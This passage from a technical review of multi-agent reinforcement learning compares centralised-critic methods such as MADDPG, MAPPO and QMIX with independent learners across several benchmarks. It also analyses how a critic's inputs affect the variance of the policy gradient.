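The advantage was smaller in cooperative navigation, where agents can see each other's positions. With three agents, MADDPG's average distance from a landmark was 1.767, compared with 1.858 for DDPG, and MADDPG had 44% fewer collisions. With six agents, the distances were almost equal, at 3.345 and 3.350, and MADDPG had 14% fewer collisions.

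The same paper reports some of the few results with competing agents. In predator–prey with slightly faster prey, MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, compared with 9.4 for DDPG predators. Against MADDPG prey, the figures were 11.0 and 10.3. In physical deception, two cooperating agents faced an adversary trained with MADDPG. The agents reached their target 94.4% of the time when trained with MADDPG and 68.9% when trained with DDPG, while the adversary succeeded 39.2% and 59.0% of the time, respectively.

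These results support the centralised critic, but the independent learners in the experiments were fairly weak. Lowe and colleagues did not test independent PPO.

### A benchmark of nine methods

In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) compared nine methods on 25 tasks, with five random seeds for each. They tuned each method separately in each environment. The table gives the highest average return during training for six of the methods on five of the tasks. Returns are comparable only within a row.

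| Task | Independent Q-learning | Independent PPO | MADDPG | COMA | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker–listener | −18.4 | −13.1 | −13.6 | −30.4 | −10.7 | −11.6 |
| Cooperative navigation | −132.6 | −133.9 | −141.7 | −204.3 | −133.5 | −126.6 |
| StarCraft map *MMM2* | 13.7 | 11.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 17.8 | 18.4 |
| Foraging, four agents, three food items | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
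| Warehouse, four robots | 0.7 | 31.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 49.4 | 0.3 |

In most tasks, MADDPG did worse than every other method except COMA. Even in speaker–listener, independent PPO did about as well as MADDPG. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute MADDPG's low scores to the bias of the Gumbel-softmax estimator, which it uses for discrete actions. Tilbury and colleagues' later experiments, in which better estimators raised MADDPG's returns, support that explanation. The explanation would not apply to continuous actions. According to the benchmark, COMA did poorly because its estimates of each action's contribution had very high variance.

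The on-policy methods had a large advantage because the benchmark gave them ten times as many samples as the off-policy methods. In the particle tasks, for example, they trained for 20 million time steps instead of 2 million. Papoudakis and colleagues consider this fair because on-policy methods cannot reuse old samples and are not generally slower when the simulator is fast. It would not be fair for a developer training physical robots, which collect samples slowly.

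Comparing MAPPO with independent PPO tests the centralised critic more cleanly, since the two differ in little else. In the warehouse with four robots, MAPPO's return was 55% higher. With two robots, MAPPO's return was 21.2 and independent PPO's was 20.2. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that four robots often block one another in the narrow passages, where each robot's own view is not enough, while two robots rarely do.

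The centralised critics didn't solve the climbing game, in which A with A earns 11 and B with B earns 7. The best possible return over 25 rounds is 275. MAPPO, independent PPO and two simpler related algorithms earned exactly 175 in every run, which is the return from always playing B with B. MADDPG averaged 170. Independent Q-learning had the highest average, 195, so at least one of its runs must have done better than always playing B with B.

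### MAPPO with the same amount of data

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, removed the tenfold difference in samples by training MADDPG, QMIX and the PPO methods for a comparable number of steps. They also tuned MADDPG and QMIX with searches as large as those for the PPO methods. On three particle tasks, MAPPO performed about as well as QMIX, and it beat MADDPG on speaker–listener. Independent PPO was slightly behind MAPPO on that task and on one other.

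Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO, independent PPO and QMIX on 23 StarCraft maps, with six seeds each. With the better of two designs for its critic's input, MAPPO had a median win rate at least as high as QMIX's on every map. Independent PPO was within four percentage points of MAPPO on 22 of the maps. The exception was a battle of 27 units against 30, where MAPPO won 93.8% of games, independent PPO 69.5% and QMIX 39.1%. Yu and colleagues also summarise an earlier study in which independent PPO had high win rates on several hard StarCraft maps but performed worse than QMIX overall.

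The centralised critic mattered more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. With two players, independent PPO averaged 24.00 points and MAPPO 23.89. MAPPO's results relative to independent PPO improved with each added player, and with five players MAPPO averaged 23.04 points and independent PPO 20.75.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven methods on fully cooperative tasks, giving every method the same number of steps on a given task. It omits MADDPG and independent learners. MAPPO, MAA2C, QPLEX (a later value-factorisation method) and CDS (a version of QPLEX that encourages agents to behave differently) were the most consistent. COMA was among the weakest.

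Value factorisation fell behind MAPPO as teams grew. In cooperative navigation with four agents, QPLEX scored −767 and MAPPO −971. With eight agents, QPLEX fell to −13,260, with a large spread between seeds, and MAPPO scored −5,926. In a task where six agents stand on pressure plates to open a series of rooms, MAPPO scored −494 and QMIX −3,462. MAPPO also trained faster, averaging about 3 hours in cooperative navigation, compared with 15 for QMIX and 21 for QPLEX. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the longer training times mainly to the off-policy methods' large replay buffers. MAPPO performed consistently, but it and every other method failed on two of their tasks.

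*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) compares independent and centralised Q-learning, both without neural networks, in a game where two predators chase two prey. The centralised learner keeps one table of values for the team's 25 joint actions. Its predators coordinated no more than independent ones on either a small or a larger grid. Each predator chose its move by averaging the table over its partner's five actions with equal weights, which amounts to assuming the partner acts uniformly at random.

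When both predators took the best joint action in the table instead, they caught faster prey in 42% less time on the small grid. This did not help on the larger grid, where the predators in most cases had never tried the best joint action. A single predator could catch prey in this game, so coordination was less necessary than in the climbing game. The experiment did not test whether a learned model of the partner would have done better than equal weights.

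### What the benchmarks leave out

Where these studies include MADDPG, they use the agents' true policies in its critic target, so they are only indirect evidence about inferring policies. Lowe and colleagues compared inferred policies with true ones only in the speaker–listener task. Replacing the true policies with learned models would not remove the Gumbel-softmax bias and would add the models' own errors. So in tasks with discrete actions and a fast simulator, there is little reason to expect MADDPG with inferred policies to beat MAPPO.

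Most of the results also depend on parameter sharing, in which all the agents use one network and pool their experience. Papoudakis and colleagues found that this raised average returns in every environment except the matrix games. Agents with private policies cannot share parameters, so MAPPO might perform worse for them than in the benchmarks. In the speaker–listener task, though, the two agents have different roles, so Yu and colleagues did not share parameters, and MAPPO still beat MADDPG.

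### Why a centralised critic does not change the average gradient

Lyu and colleagues, in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why centralised critics don't help with the climbing game. They compare a critic that receives every agent's history of observations and actions with a decentralised critic that receives only the ego agent's. If both critics are exact, their values satisfy

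$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(h, a) \mid h_i, a_i\right],$$

where $h_i$ and $a_i$ are the ego agent's history and action, and $h$ and $a$ are those of all the agents. The decentralised value is the average of the centralised one over whatever the others might have seen and done. The actor can respond only to its own history, so its gradient takes the same average in either case. The two critics therefore give the same expected gradient.

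In the climbing game, the centralised critic can learn all nine payoffs. But if the partner chooses at random, the ego agent's gradient still depends on each action's average payoff, and C has the highest average. Lyu and colleagues ran both methods 50 times, and each method ended with both agents choosing C. A single controller that chose both agents' actions always found the solution where both choose A.

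"Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" proves that the centralised critic's gradient has a variance at least as high as the decentralised critic's. In the paper's Morning Game, one agent chooses cereal or pickles and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn 0. If both agents choose at random, the decentralised critic values cereal at 1.5 every time. The centralised critic values it at 3 or 0, depending on what the other agent chose, and this variation enters the gradient.

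The other agents' observations are another source of variance. In another example, two agents each try to guess what the other has observed. They get 10 if both are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. The decentralised critic always gives a value of 0, while the centralised critic's values have a variance of 50.

These proofs assume exact critics, but in practice a centralised critic is often easier to learn. In the Morning Game, it needs only a few samples of each combination of choices, whereas the decentralised critic has to average out the partner's choices. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between bias and variance, and recommend decentralised critics as the default where centralised training is impossible or cumbersome.

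They also warn against critics that receive the true state but no histories, because such critics can bias the gradient. These critics assign no value to gathering information, since the state already contains that information. They prefer a critic that takes both the state and the histories.

The equality also assumes that the data come from the current policies, but MADDPG's replay buffer includes data from older ones. An independent critic trained from the buffer averages over the other agents' old behaviour, so its gradient can point in a different direction from that of a centralised critic trained with up-to-date next actions.

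### Teammates outside the learner's control

*Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the critic should also receive the histories of teammates outside the learner's control during training. The learner controls only some of the agents in a team. The others follow fixed policies that the learner does not know, and their number and types vary between episodes.

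McAlinden and colleagues use the critic's value as a baseline. The learner subtracts the critic's estimate of the situation's value from an estimate of the return that followed an action. It trains the actor on this difference, called the advantage, which is positive when the action did better than expected. McAlinden and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average with or without the teammates' histories, so including them affects only its variance.

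Let $\sigma_Q$ be the standard deviation of an action's value across the teammates' possible histories, $\sigma_V$ the standard deviation of the baseline, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two. If both critics start from equally noisy return estimates, including the histories changes the variance by

$$\sigma_V^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_Q\sigma_V .$$

This is negative, so the variance falls, when

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_V}{2\sigma_Q}.$$

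The histories help when teammates who raise the action's value also raise the current policy's expected return, and the baseline does not vary much more than the action's value.

In McAlinden and colleagues' example, two controlled agents and four uncontrolled ones each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if all six match. The uncontrolled agents mostly choose 0 half the time and mostly choose 1 the other half. The controlled agents choose 0 in 80% of cases. For action 0, $\sigma_Q$ is 0.326 and $\sigma_V$ is 0.229 at the last step, and the correlation is 1, well above the threshold of 0.35. Including the histories reduces the variance of the advantage from 0.221 to 0.124.

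If the pair plays 0 in only 20% of cases, the situation is better when the teammates mostly choose 1, but action 0 is still better when they mostly choose 0. The correlation becomes −1, and the histories increase the variance. (The paper gives the new variance as 0.281, but the four terms in its calculation add up to 0.265.) McAlinden and colleagues conjecture that the favourable case should be more common in practice, because a policy that often takes an action has a baseline close to that action's value.

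The experiments used Stag Hunt, where a predator can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes at least two acting together, and a failed attempt at a stag loses the team points. With a transformer-based learner, giving the critic the histories led to higher returns with all four types of uncontrolled teammate. The gains were 0.50, 0.38, 0.27 and 0.20, and all but the smallest were statistically significant. The significance tests treated each pairing of a training seed with a teammate seed as a separate data point. Pairs that share a seed are not independent, so the results may be less certain than the p-values suggest.

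In a StarCraft battle of eight units against nine, the histories significantly helped another learner, POAM, with all five types of teammate but made no significant difference for the transformer.

### Why the two results agree

Lyu and colleagues find that extra information in the critic adds variance, whereas McAlinden and colleagues find that it can reduce it. The results differ because the methods use the critic differently. In Lyu and colleagues' analysis, the critic's value directly multiplies the gradient, so fluctuations in the value also make the gradient fluctuate. In McAlinden and colleagues' analysis, the return estimate already fluctuates with the teammates' behaviour, and a baseline that fluctuates with it can cancel some of the variation.

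A small change to the Morning Game can show both effects. Suppose half of the partners always choose milk and half always choose vodka, and a partner's history reveals which kind it is. The ego agent still picks cereal half the time. The table shows four quantities that a learner could use to weight the gradient for cereal.

| Quantity | Milk partner | Vodka partner | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
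| Decentralised critic's value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Centralised critic's value | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Reward minus a baseline without the partner's history | 2 | −1 | 2.25 |
| Reward minus a baseline with the partner's history | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Without the partner's history, the baseline is 1, the average of the four rewards. With the history, it is 1.5 for a milk partner and 0.5 for a vodka partner. The first two rows show Lyu and colleagues' comparison, where the extra information raises the variance, and the last two show McAlinden and colleagues' comparison, where it lowers the variance. For pickles, the correlation is negative, and the history raises the variance of the advantage from 0.25 to 1.0. But the history still lowers the variance averaged over the ego agent's two actions, from 1.25 to 1.0.

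Neither result depends on a model of another agent's policy. A developer with access to the other agents' observations and actions can give them to an on-policy value critic instead of using them to fit models of those agents' policies. This is simpler, and the benchmarks above suggest that it is the better starting point when fresh data are easy to collect.

### When inferring policies are the better choice

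**Off-policy learning.** A value critic like MAPPO's cannot easily use old experience, because the rewards in it reflect how the others behaved at the time. A critic over joint actions can use it if the learner supplies the others' current next actions. Reusing data matters most when collecting it is slow. For robots that act ten times a second, 2 million steps take about 56 hours and 20 million take 23 days. If the learner can read the others' policies, it should use them, or QMIX if the team shares a reward. If the others do not learn, their recorded next actions are enough. Inferring the others' policies is useful when they keep learning and their policies are private. It is uncertain how much data this would save, since MAPPO needed about as many steps as MADDPG in Yu and colleagues' particle tasks.

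**Separately owned agents.** QMIX usually can't be used when the agents belong to different parties, because it needs a shared reward and every agent's network. MAPPO can be used if the owners share fresh logs after every update. MADDPG with inferred policies can learn from logs that arrive late or in large batches, and it works with conflicting rewards because each agent has its own critic. The evidence for this setting is thin, because the benchmarks from 2020 onwards that include MADDPG cover only cooperative tasks, and Lowe and colleagues' competitive experiments used the true policies.

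Learning models of other agents' policies can take less communication than sending the policies' weights. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Donatus, Ter and Udekwe, 2025) lists communication constraints among the obstacles to using multi-agent learning on real roads. A centralised critic already needs the other agents' observations and actions, so fitting models to the same data requires no further messages. For the 5,800-parameter network from earlier, at four bytes per number, sending one agent's weights at each of 6,250 updates would take about 145 megabytes, while the log of its 20 observed values and one action over 625,000 steps takes about 53. With a million parameters, the weights would take 25 gigabytes.

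Learned models save less communication if the agents send their policies less often, and Redder and colleagues found that agents can learn well from policies that arrive late. If sending even the observations takes too much communication, only the methods in the last row of the access table remain, and independent PPO has the strongest benchmark results among them.
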